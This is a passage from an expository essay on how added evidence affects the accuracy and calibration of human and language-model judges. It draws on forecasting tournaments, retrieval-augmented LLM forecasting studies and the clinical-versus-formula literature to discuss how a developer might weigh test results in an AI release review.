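The handwriting and ulcer tasks turned out to be learnable, much to the researchers' surprise. Labels raised accuracy by 24 and 18 percentage points, and confidence rose by less than that. In the other three tasks the labels taught people almost nothing, and both groups were overconfident by 13 to 26 points. (Students joined whichever group met at a convenient time, so the groups might have differed a little anyway, but hardly enough to explain 24 points.)

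These labels are a different kind of information from the handicappers' extra variables. An extra variable adds detail about the case in front of the judge, while she can learn from a solved example what the variables mean. For an AI developer, a thirteenth test on a new model would be another variable, and a solved example would be an earlier model's full test results together with a record of what that model went on to do.

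### Three years of geopolitical forecasts

The largest body of evidence against a general rule that more information makes people overconfident comes from a forecasting tournament. IARPA, an agency that funds research for US intelligence, paid several university groups to forecast world events. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people in one of these groups made on 344 questions. One question was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a given date. Forecasters divided 100% among the possible outcomes and could update their forecasts as often as they liked. The researchers measured each forecaster's confidence as the probability she gave to the outcome she thought most likely, and checked how often that outcome occurred.

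On average the forecasters were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives it as 3. An earlier review of laboratory studies had estimated overconfidence at 9%. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive an hour of training or none. The training taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average several opinions and beware of overconfidence.

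| Condition | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

One hour of training roughly halved overconfidence among forecasters working alone, and the effect lasted over the following year. Working in teams mainly improved accuracy. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues credit the group's accuracy to training, teams and "tracking", which meant putting the best forecasters together in elite teams.

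Calibration was worst at the top of the scale. Forecasters declared themselves absolutely certain in 7.8% of their forecasts, and those came true only 84% of the time. Under log loss, each miss would have received an infinite penalty. The most extreme forecasts did worst when people made them early, before much evidence had arrived.

Forecasters' confidence and accuracy rose together over time. In the first month of the first year, they were 59.0% confident and 57.0% correct. In the last month of the third year, they were 76.4% confident and 76.1% correct. Different questions were open in those two months, but both numbers also rose within questions as the closing date approached, with a small and steady gap between them.

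The simplified Brier penalty from the football study allows a comparison of these results, but only the change along each row is meaningful because the tasks differ in difficulty.

| Study | More evidence | Correct | Confidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse racing, as retold | 5 to 40 variables | 17% to 17% | 19% to 30% | 0.142 to 0.158 |
| Clinical case | one part to all four | 26% to 28% | 33% to 53% | 0.197 to 0.264 |
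| College football | 6 to 30 measures | 63% to 67% | 68% to 79% | 0.236 to 0.236 |
| Geopolitical tournament | first month to last | 57% to 76% | 59% to 76% | 0.246 to 0.182 |

The tournament wasn't an experiment on the amount of information, though, because nobody assigned forecasters to read more or less. An approaching deadline is also powerful evidence in itself. If the question is whether a government will fall by 1 June and it is still in office on 30 May, the answer is fairly plain. The laboratory studies held the case fixed and added details, which is closer to what happens when a developer runs another test on a finished model.

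It is also hard to tell what kept the forecasters so well calibrated. They all knew that the researchers would score them with the Brier rule, saw their scores as questions closed, and used forms that made them consider every possible outcome, so the study can't separate the effects of these conditions. People with three years in the tournament were about as well calibrated as people with one, so experience alone did little. Forecasters who rated themselves as experts on a question were not reliably more accurate or better calibrated than the rest.

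### Is there a best amount of information?

Some theorists have proposed an inverted U, in which decisions improve with more information up to a point and then get worse. Casey's results for loan officers fit this pattern reasonably well. But Handzic's review of earlier studies found that performance sometimes followed an inverted U, sometimes fell steadily and sometimes didn't change.

The most famous evidence for information overload comes from consumer research, and it rests on a questionable comparison. Jacoby, Speller and Kohn (1974) gave people descriptions of competing brands and varied both the number of brands and the number of facts about each one. They counted a choice as correct if it was the brand closest to the preferences the person had stated beforehand. They concluded that people with more information made poorer choices but felt more satisfied with them. Russo replied the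 same year in *More Information Is Better* that the analysis had confused the effect of adding brands with the effect of adding facts about each brand. Someone picking at random finds the best of four brands 25% of the time but the best of 12 only 8% of the time, so adding brands lowers the success rate even if nobody is overloaded. Once Russo allowed for this, the same data suggested that people chose better with more information.

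Russo's objection matters for a release review because more tests add facts about the options without adding options. The part of the consumer data that looked most like overload therefore doesn't apply to release reviews.

An inverted U could still arise for another reason, which also explains why the studies disagree. Take *n* signals that each have an error variance of 1 and an error correlation of *r*. The average of the signals then has an error variance of *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*, as the previous section derived. Now suppose that the judge is inconsistent, as Slovic's handicappers were, and that each extra signal adds a little more random error, *c*, to her judgement. The total is

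$$\text{error variance}=r+\frac{1-r}{n}+cn$$

As the number of signals *n* increases, the second term shrinks and the third grows, so the total is lowest at $n=\sqrt{(1-r)/c}$. With *r* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.005, that is 10 signals.

| Number of signals | Error left in the evidence | Judge's inconsistency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.010 | 0.760 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.025 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.050 | 0.600 |
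| 20 | 0.525 | 0.100 | 0.625 |
| 40 | 0.513 | 0.200 | 0.713 |

Comparing two signals with ten would show that more information helps this judge, comparing five with 20 would show no effect, and comparing ten with 40 would show harm. All three results would be correct. The steady growth in inconsistency is an assumption, and the best number of signals depends entirely on *c*, so there is no reason to expect the same peak for loan officers and AI reviewers. A judge who applies a written formula has a *c* of zero and therefore no peak, which is one reason formulas often outperform experts.

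### Why people give extra facts the wrong weight

Inconsistency adds random error, but irrelevant facts can also push judgements in a predictable direction. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) asked people to make predictions about individuals. Some participants received only relevant facts, and others received the same facts mixed with irrelevant ones. The irrelevant facts made predictions less extreme, which the researchers called the *dilution effect*. They suggested that a few ordinary details make somebody seem less similar to a typical member of an unusual group.

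The fictional release review shows how much this could matter. The base rate of serious harm is 10%, and a failure on test 9 raises it to 25%. Suppose the report also mentions that the model writes good poetry, and that harmful and harmless models do so equally often. The likelihood ratio of that fact is 1, so the probability should stay at 25%. A reviewer who instead averages what each fact suggests on its own, 25% for the failed test and 10% for the poetry, ends up at 17.5%. If she holds models back above 20%, the poetry has changed her decision. (A pass on a *relevant* test should lower the probability, of course. The error lies in treating every reassuring line of the report as if it came from such a test.)

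Critics of this interpretation reply that people normally assume what they are told is relevant. This is sensible in conversation, because speakers tend to leave out what doesn't matter. A participant who reads an odd detail in an experiment may reasonably infer that the experimenter included it for a reason, and then try to use it. On this view, the participants' reasoning was fine, but the experiment misled them.

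The remedy depends on which of the two explanations is right. If dilution happens because people assume that the facts they are given are relevant, telling them that the facts were drawn at random, or marking routine test results as routine, should be enough. If it happens because people judge by similarity or average the evidence, labels won't help much and someone has to remove the irrelevant results. Either way, a developer who puts every available result into the main report without indicating which ones bear on the decision risks dilution.

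Dilution pulls predictions back towards the average, which seems to conflict with the evidence of growing confidence. Which effect occurs may depend on whether people can fit the new facts into an explanation. Tsai and colleagues suggest that judges don't allow for the cognitive limits that stop them from using additional information well. Markman adds that having more facts gives people more freedom to pick those that support what they already think. Fischhoff and Slovic suggest that even slight familiarity with a task gives people many hypotheses about how to do it, which they assume to be correct without properly testing them.

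More facts don't always make people more confident, however. In a study of the "illusion of information adequacy", people decided whether two schools should merge after reading the arguments for one side or for both. As Temple Law's *Of Course Half the Information Is Enough* recounts, those who read one side were more confident than those who read both. When those who had read one side then read the other, their confidence fell, according to South Seattle Emerald's *When Do We Have Enough Information to Make a Decision?* (2024). So more information can lower confidence if it plainly contradicts the judge's view. Football statistics rarely do that, since almost any team has some good numbers and some bad ones.

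People may also stop using information earlier than they realise. In an experiment in *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2018), participants expected to need to see many more paintings to form an opinion than they actually needed. A reviewer who asks for twelve tests may likewise make up her mind after four, in which case the other eight could do little except reassure her.

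### What separates help from harm

Extra information helped most when it was new. Tournament forecasters received news that hadn't existed when a question opened, while the handicappers received variables they had already ranked as less useful than their first choices. Before running another test, a developer could therefore ask reviewers to predict its result from the tests they already have. If they predict it well for several models in a row, the test adds little information but will probably still make them more confident.

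People also need a way to learn what a signal means. The students with labelled handwriting samples learned it in five minutes because each sample came with its answer. The students who studied share prices had answers too, but the charts seem to have contained nothing they could learn to use. AI reviewers are often worse off than either group because they get so few answers to learn from. The tournament's forecasters received regular feedback, so their good calibration is only weak evidence that reviewers' confidence will match their accuracy. An hour of the tournament's training would still be easy to try.

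The order of the evidence also matters. Basketball fans who saw names and statistics together relied more on the names. Reviewers could first give a probability based on the tests with the best record, and only then see the transcripts and other vivid material and justify any change to their estimate. No study described here tested this procedure, but it would at least record how much weight reviewers gave the later material.

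A developer can measure reviewers' inconsistency without waiting for outcomes. Reviewers could judge a five-test report and a twelve-test report on each of several past models, with the models' names removed, then judge the same reports again some weeks later. If their probability estimates change more for the longer reports, the seven extra tests have added noise, as the extra variables did for the handicappers. Those tests would then need to provide enough new evidence to make up for the noise.

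## What more information does to language models' judgement

Language models now do much of the reading that reviewers once did themselves, including grading test answers, searching transcripts and summarising results. A model may therefore determine how much weight a piece of evidence gets before any person sees it. If a model summarises the twelve results of the fictional review, adding a thirteenth could improve or worsen its judgement, as it could a person's. Researchers have tested the effect of extra information mainly with forecasting questions, because they can check the outcomes.

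### Forecasts with and without news

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) gave 500 yes-or-no questions from forecasting sites to two small language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The answer turned out to be yes for 15% of the questions. Each model forecast the answers twice, once without news and once with summaries of up to ten relevant articles published before the forecast date.

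The news made both models' Brier scores worse. Qwen2.5-7B went from 0.159 to 0.250, the score a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. Its average forecast rose from 33% to 49%, although only 15% of the events happened. The Brier score includes the square of the gap between those two averages, and the growth of that gap from 0.18 to 0.34 accounts for 0.083 of the 0.091 increase. The model became slightly better at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't, but it seems to have treated any coverage of an event as evidence that the event was likely. A prompt that stressed base rates, together with a stricter filter on articles, lowered the score to 0.184, which is still worse than the 0.127 it would have got by always answering 15%.

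Lu and Zhang used two controls to help interpret the result. First, because the model's forecasts vary at random, they ran the same forecaster twice. Individual forecasts moved by 6 percentage points on average, and 12% crossed the 50% line by chance. For the second control, they added five invented articles that gave equal weight to yes and no. Random movements would mostly cancel out over 500 questions, but these balanced articles raised the average forecast by 3.6 points and the Brier score to 0.272. Five fabricated articles that contradicted the model's original forecast raised the score to 0.346. Attributing the fabricated articles to a major news agency rather than an obscure website made no difference.

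News doesn't always make small models' forecasts worse. *Hindcast* (2026) tested a model closely related to Lu and Zhang's second model on prediction markets. News turned 91 of the model's correct calls into wrong ones and only 64 wrong calls into correct ones, yet the model's Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.230 because it was less confident when it was wrong. In both studies, the news seems to have pulled forecasts towards 50%, which helps a model that is often confidently wrong but hurts one when the answer to most of its questions is no.

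Current models gain more clearly. *ForecastGym* (2026) compared five of them with and without search results.

| Study | Model | Brier score without retrieved text | With retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Zhang | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.159 | 0.250 |
| Lu and Zhang | Hermes-3 8B | 0.192 | 0.226 |
| *Hindcast* | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| *ForecastGym* | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.260 | 0.217 |
| *ForecastGym* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.279 | 0.244 |
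| *ForecastGym* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.300 | 0.218 |
| *ForecastGym* | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.258 | 0.220 |
| *ForecastGym* | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.266 | 0.208 |

The studies used different questions, so only comparisons along a row mean much. All five current models did worse than a constant 50% without evidence and better than it with evidence. They still trailed the prediction market, which scored 0.176. (GPT-6.1 Sol came out after the questions had resolved, but its score without evidence gives no sign that it already knew the answers.)

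*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol. Models that read more pages per question tended to gain more from retrieval (rank correlation 0.83), while the gain was only weakly related to a model's accuracy without tools (0.24). The sample is small, and the models that read more may also have been better at using what they read, so this doesn't show that making a given model read more would help it. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that more text generally harms strong models.

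Studies like these can overstate the value of information if the search returns articles written after the event. On 60 settled questions, *ForecastGym* found a Brier score of 0.224 with evidence saved at the time of the forecast. With evidence retrieved later through the search engine Exa, filtered by date, the score was 0.080. Most of that improvement probably came from leaked answers.

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) also used Exa and removed the late articles they noticed. They asked GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 150 questions, with and without up to ten news snippets. With the news, GPT-5 got five more questions right, while the other three models got three to six fewer. Differences that small could easily be chance, and all four models are now more than a year old. News helped every model on finance and none on technology, but each category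 had only 25 questions. The accuracy figures are safer to use than the paper's Brier scores, some of which are impossible. The paper reports a score of 0.40 for GPT-4.1 on geopolitics, where it got 22 of 25 questions right, but a forecaster that gives the correct outcome at least a 50% chance on 22 of 25 questions can't score above 0.34.

The paper's individual cases are more informative than its averages. A model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer after reading headlines that called such a rise "likely". A model without news correctly took MATS to be an academic programme when asked whether MATS applications would open in March. With news, it took MATS to be the Mid-America Trucking Show and got the answer wrong. The news snippets may have been accurate in both cases.

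A single strong signal can also lead a model to neglect the rest of the evidence. According to *Do Your Own Research* (2026), every model tested converged on the market price when it could see one, without reliably beating it. A model that reads a colleague's verdict before the test results might similarly adopt that verdict, and its agreement would then give the reviewers very little new information.

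### Helpful, irrelevant and misleading text

Retrieved text helps much more when it names the right answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting. The model answered open-ended questions correctly 86% to 94% of the time when the news passages in its prompt mentioned the answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. Some of this gap may come from the questions, since news reports tend to name the favourite and favourites often win.

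*Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) directly controlled the content of the extra information. For each of 6,828 school science questions, another model wrote two helpful, two irrelevant and two misleading snippets. The table shows the share of questions that two small models answered correctly when they reasoned step by step first. Each figure for a single snippet is the average of the results for the two snippets of that kind.

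| Added text | Qwen3-8B | Hunyuan-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.2% | 83.1% |
| One helpful snippet | 95.7% | 87.0% |
| One irrelevant snippet | 94.7% | 82.6% |
| One misleading snippet | 78.6% | 69.9% |
| Two misleading snippets | 77.0% | 62.5% |
| One helpful and one misleading | 93.0% | 83.3% |

Misleading text lowered accuracy far more than helpful text raised it, partly because Qwen3-8B had little room to improve. Placing a correct statement next to the false one restored most of the lost accuracy. The first kind of helpful snippet raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 97.1%, but the second lowered it to 94.3%, so the average for helpful snippets hides opposite effects. In the paper's published example, the second snippet is a true statement about the wrong answer option, which might explain the fall.

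Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning amplifies the harm from misinformation, but their figures support only a weaker claim. Misinformation reduced accuracy more when models reasoned because their accuracy started higher. Reasoning still gave better results in every misleading condition except one, where Hunyuan-7B, given two false snippets, did about one point worse with reasoning than without.

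*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model adopts a source's error more often when the error matches an answer the model already finds plausible. Testers who feed a model arbitrary wrong values would therefore underestimate the risk of it adopting an error. For example, a summariser that already leans towards "safe" would probably accept a false pass from a faulty test more readily than a nonsensical result.

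Repetition affects models in different ways. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested how models judge claims backed by three news reports. When the reports were worded differently instead of identically, Gemini Pro's acceptance rate rose from 76% to 100%, while Llama 3.2's fell from 71% to 34%. Neither result shows that a model can recognise independent reporting, because three differently worded articles may all come from one witness.

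Weak evidence can offset strong evidence, much as irrelevant facts dilute people's predictions. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that conviction rates in simulated trials fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Both large and small models departed from Bayes' rule in this way, even when prompted to follow it.

### Recognising a good source without relying on it

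A language model could misuse evidence because it can't tell which source is better, or because it can tell but doesn't act on it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) separated these two causes in 13 models, using fictional scenarios in which two sources contradict each other. One source had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which report it supported. Then they swapped the two records and kept everything else the same.

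If past records predict accuracy and only two answers are possible, the better source's report has a likelihood ratio of 7 and the other's has a ratio of 1. A model that used the records and had no other basis for choosing between the reports would always choose the better source's, so swapping the records would change its choice every time, an effect of 100 points.

| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping the records |
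|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

All six models could identify the better source, but they differed widely in how much they relied on it. A developer who checks only that a summariser can name the test with the best record would learn almost nothing about whether the summary gives that test more weight. The table doesn't rank the models' overall judgement. GPT-5.4 barely used the records, but its choices changed by 75 points depending on whether two speakers were relaying one observation or two separate ones, compared with 42 points for GPT-6 Sol.

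Instructions helped some models. In two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, restating the facts about each source raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 to 26 points in one and from 5 to 14 in the other. Organising those facts by source made no clear difference, but adding an explicit rule for weighing evidence brought both models to about 65 points. With the same additions, a 9-billion-parameter model stayed below 1 point. Zhang and colleagues tested only Qwen models, so a developer would have to test its own summariser.

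### When a file looks complete

A reader also has to judge whether the evidence is enough. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, tested this with medical scoring systems that have a fixed threshold. One counts points for stroke risk, and two or more mean high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two, so nothing else in the record could change the result. A patient with hypertension but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and stroke history are missing, could have anywhere from one point to four.

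In one experiment, models compared two patients' records and chose the one that contained enough information to determine the patient's score. Adding a relevant fact to the other record, while still leaving it insufficient, raised Claude Opus 4.5's error rate from 12.5% to 23.3% of pairs at the highest reasoning setting tested. Irrelevant text of the same length instead made models more likely to call a record incomplete, though reasoning removed most of that effect.

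Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 showed the bias strongly, with errors rising from 34% to 53%. At its maximum reasoning setting, errors rose only from 1.7% to 5.0%. This was a difference of four errors in 120 pairs between adding the fact to the unsettled record and adding it to the settled one, and the confidence interval included zero. The strongest models may no longer have much of this bias, or the test may have become too easy to reveal it. In a release review, a model with the bias could treat a file of twelve relevant tests as sufficient even if it lacked the one test that could change the decision.

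Models' stated confidence has a similar weakness. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), missing information lowered confidence by about 5 points, but conflicting information hardly changed it. Training might help. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026), Li, Shung and Stadie trained a model's confidence to match how often it answers correctly with each set of evidence. After training, its confidence depended on which evidence was present as well as how much.

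### Several models reading together

A developer could ask several models to read the evidence and compare their conclusions. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tried this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 202 forecasting questions. Groups of three models made independent forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and then revised their own. The group's forecast was the median of the three.

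| Group | Background information | Log loss before | Log loss after | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | all members had all of it | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | each member had a different part | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | all members had all of it | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | each member had a different part | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

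Groups of different models improved by about 4%, while groups of copies of one model didn't improve. We would expect this if copies share errors, but the evidence is fairly weak. The researchers ran four tests without correcting for their number, and a standard correction would require a *p*-value below 0.0125. Mixing models also doesn't guarantee that their votes are independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* used ten different judges, and 28% of panels' results looked statistically significant when every vote was counted as independent but not under a more careful test.

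The background information had no significant effect on the first forecasts. Full information lowered the log loss of the different models by 0.038, with a standard error of 0.039, so the true effect could range from a slight harm to an improvement about five times as large as the gain from deliberation. Gemini had condensed the information from human forecasters' comments into three short units, and Schneider and Schramm suspect that this lost some nuance. A model that condenses test reports for a release review could also lose nuance.

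### Checking what a model used

A model's explanation does not always show reviewers which evidence mattered. Sarfati and colleagues tested this by removing one news article at a time from the prompt. In 460 cases the removal moved the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points, but in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it normally varies. When they inserted a misleading article, the model usually followed it and cited it. It followed the article without mentioning it on only 2.5% of questions. The model had 8 billion parameters, so these rates may not apply to stronger models.

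The same method would work on a release report. A developer could delete test 9 from the file, ask the model again for its probability of harm, and compare the change with the difference between two readings of the complete file. If deleting a test with a good record changes nothing, the model isn't using that test, even if its summary cites it. Adding a second copy of the test should not change the probability either way, and if the probability rises, the model is counting the same evidence twice.

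## Fixed formulas against overall impressions

A reviewer may weight the same twelve results differently each time she reads them, whereas a formula always applies the same weights. Psychologists were comparing the two methods in the 1940s, and in 1954 Paul Meehl published an influential book on whether clinical psychologists predict better by judgement or by statistics. In these comparisons, an expert forms an overall impression of each case, a formula turns the same evidence into a number, and researchers check which predicted the outcome more accurately. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, count discussion among colleagues as part of the expert's method, so a committee that talks until it agrees still relies on an overall impression.

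Meehl reviewed about 20 studies and found that statistical predictions were better than clinicians' predictions. *On ignoring scientific evidence* (Hogarth, 2006) reports that clinicians were outraged. Holt, the most persistent critic, complained that the comparison was unfair because researchers had developed the formulas on one set of cases before testing them on another, while the clinicians had no such trial run. That complaint matters less for AI releases, because there are too few outcomes to give either formulas or people much of a trial run.

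### How large the difference is

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties. The studies that favoured experts followed no clear pattern, and the overall result held regardless of the experts' experience.

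*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) did the same for predictions about employees and students, using 25 samples from 17 studies. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome. It has two columns for formulas because a formula fitted to a sample also fits that sample's chance patterns. The first estimates how well the best weights for the whole population would predict, and the second estimates how well weights fitted to one sample would predict new cases.

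| Outcome | Samples | Formula, best weights | Formula, new cases | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The paper's headline result is that formulas improve the prediction of job performance by more than 50% (0.44 against 0.28). For new cases, the gain is 43%, and it disappears for two of the five outcomes. The results for new cases are more relevant to a developer, who would be fitting weights to a small sample and applying them to a new model.

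The experts still never did better than the formulas on average, even though they knew the jobs and organisations and, in many studies, had more information than the formulas used. Before any correction for fitting, the formulas had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 individual samples. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 graduate students.

### Adding signals with equal weights

Researchers had fitted the weights in many of these formulas to known outcomes. In 1979, Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that much cruder formulas also predict better than experts. He called a linear formula *proper* if its weights best fit the outcomes, and *improper* if they were chosen some other way, such as by intuition, at random or by making them all equal.

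Suppose a developer has three candidate versions of a model and wants to know which is the least risky. It has four signals for each version, and it knows the mean and standard deviation of each signal among its earlier models. (These numbers are fictional.)

| Signal | Earlier models, mean (SD) | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, % | 90 (4) | 94 | 88 | 92 |
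| Successful attacks on the refusals, per 1,000 | 30 (10) | 40 | 15 | 30 |
| Programming tasks on which the model cheated, % | 6 (2) | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Hours of work saved for an attacker | 12 (6) | 9 | 18 | 12 |

The first step is to standardise each signal by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Version A's 40 successful attacks become (40 − 30)/10, or +1. The second step is to make a higher number mean more risk for every signal. Only refusals need reversing here, which changes version A's refusal score from +1 to −1. The third step is to add the scores.

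| Signal, standardised | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, reversed | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Successful attacks | +1.0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Cheating | +1.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Hours saved | −0.5 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Total | +1.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 |

Version C looks least risky. If the developer had skipped the first step and added the raw numbers, version B would have looked least risky instead, because the count of attacks varies over the widest range and would have dominated the total.

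The choice of weights matters less. Version C stays first under any weights that count no signal more than twice as much as another. This is fairly typical, because different weightings of the same signals tend to produce similar results. If X and Y are uncorrelated standardised signals, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the two sums rises to 0.93.

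Adding also makes weak signals stronger. If *M* standardised signals each have a correlation of *v* with the outcome and *R* with one another, then

$$\text{correlation of their sum with the outcome}=v\sqrt{\frac{M}{1+(M-1)R}}$$

The sum of four signals with *v* = 0.3 and *R* = 0.2 has a correlation of 0.47. The fraction has the same form as the effective number of signals, so here too, adding signals that overlap heavily helps little.

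Dawes compared five ways of making the same predictions. The figures are again correlations with the outcome, and the fitted weights are tested on new cases.

| Prediction | Judges | Formula copied from judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
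| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The random formulas gave each signal a weight with the correct sign but an arbitrary size. In every row, they did at least as well as the judges on average, and equal weights did better than the judges. Fitted weights beat equal weights only for the psychiatric diagnoses, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or 78 patients per score. The grades had 90 students and ten signals, or nine students per signal. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 to 20 past cases per signal before they do better than equal ones. Twelve tests would therefore need 180 to 240 past releases, which would take at least 36 years at five releases a year.

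His explanation is that people are good at knowing which signals to look for and which way each one points, but bad at combining them. The formulas therefore still depend on experts to choose the signals and their directions. They also depend on each signal pointing the same way whatever the other signals show. If a high refusal rate were reassuring for weak models and suspicious for strong ones, no set of fixed weights would handle it properly.

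### Why a copy of the expert can beat the expert

A formula that copies an expert's judgement can, surprisingly, predict outcomes better than the expert does. To build one, researchers collect the expert's past judgements, fit a formula that predicts those judgements from the signals, and then use the formula in place of the expert. The formula is fitted without any outcome data, so it contains no information about the world that the expert lacks. In a study of 29 clinical psychologists, 26 of the formulas predicted the diagnosis better than the psychologists they copied.

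Each of the expert's judgements consists of what her formula would have predicted and a deviation from it. She might deviate because she noticed something special about the case, or because she was tired or had just read an alarming file. If the deviations have no relation to the outcome, then

$$\text{expert's correlation with outcome}=\text{formula's correlation with outcome}\times\text{consistency}$$

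where consistency is the correlation between her judgements and the formula's. An expert with a consistency of 0.8, whose formula has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, will reach only 0.40 herself. Slovic's handicappers, who changed their minds when they judged the same races again, would have lost accuracy in this way.

Experts could beat formulas that copy their judgements if their deviations from the formulas contained enough insight. Kuncel and colleagues cite a 2008 review of such studies, which found that the deviations typically had little or no predictive value. The one published exception that Dawes knew of concerned 43 bank loan officers who judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and their formulas 72%. But some of the financial ratios were very skewed, and when another researcher rescaled them and refitted the formulas,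 72% of the formulas did better than the officers they copied.

The copied weights seem to have contributed little. Random weights did about as well as the copied ones in the table, and clearly better for the faculty ratings. A developer that fitted a formula to its reviewers' past decisions would probably gain consistency, but equal weights could provide the same consistency with much less work.

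### The best weights, and the price of estimating them

Equal weights can't be exactly right if one signal is more accurate than another. Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for two forecasts in 1969, and Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, credit them with starting the modern literature on the subject. Take two forecasts of one quantity whose errors average zero, with variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂. If the first gets a weight of *w* and the second 1 − *w*, the combined forecast has the error variance

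$$V(w)=w^2\sigma_1^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_2^2+2w(1-w)\sigma_{12}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\sigma_{12}}$$

If two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.5 and an error covariance of 0.5, the best weight for the first is two-thirds. The combined error variance is then 0.833, compared with 0.875 for a plain average. Knowing the variances and the covariance exactly therefore reduces the error variance by about 5%.

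In practice she has to estimate them from past errors, and her estimate of *w* will miss. A miss of any size raises the error variance by

$$V(w)-V(w^*)=(w-w^*)^2\,(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\sigma_{12})$$

If the errors follow a normal distribution and she has *T* past cases, the expected error variance with estimated weights is *V*(*w*\*) multiplied by 1 + 1/(*T* − 2). With ten cases that is 0.94, which is worse than the plain average. She needs 22 cases to match the plain average. If the two variances had been 1 and 1.1, so that equal weights were nearly right, she would need about 340.

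The error added by estimating the weights rises quickly with the number of signals. With *n* signals and *T* past models, the expected increase in error variance, as a fraction of the minimum, is (*n* − 1)/(*T* − *n*). A developer who estimated weights for twelve tests from 24 past models would therefore have an expected error variance 92% above the minimum. This assumes that all twelve tests measure the same quantity and that somebody has measured its true value for each of the 24 models.

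### The forecast combination puzzle

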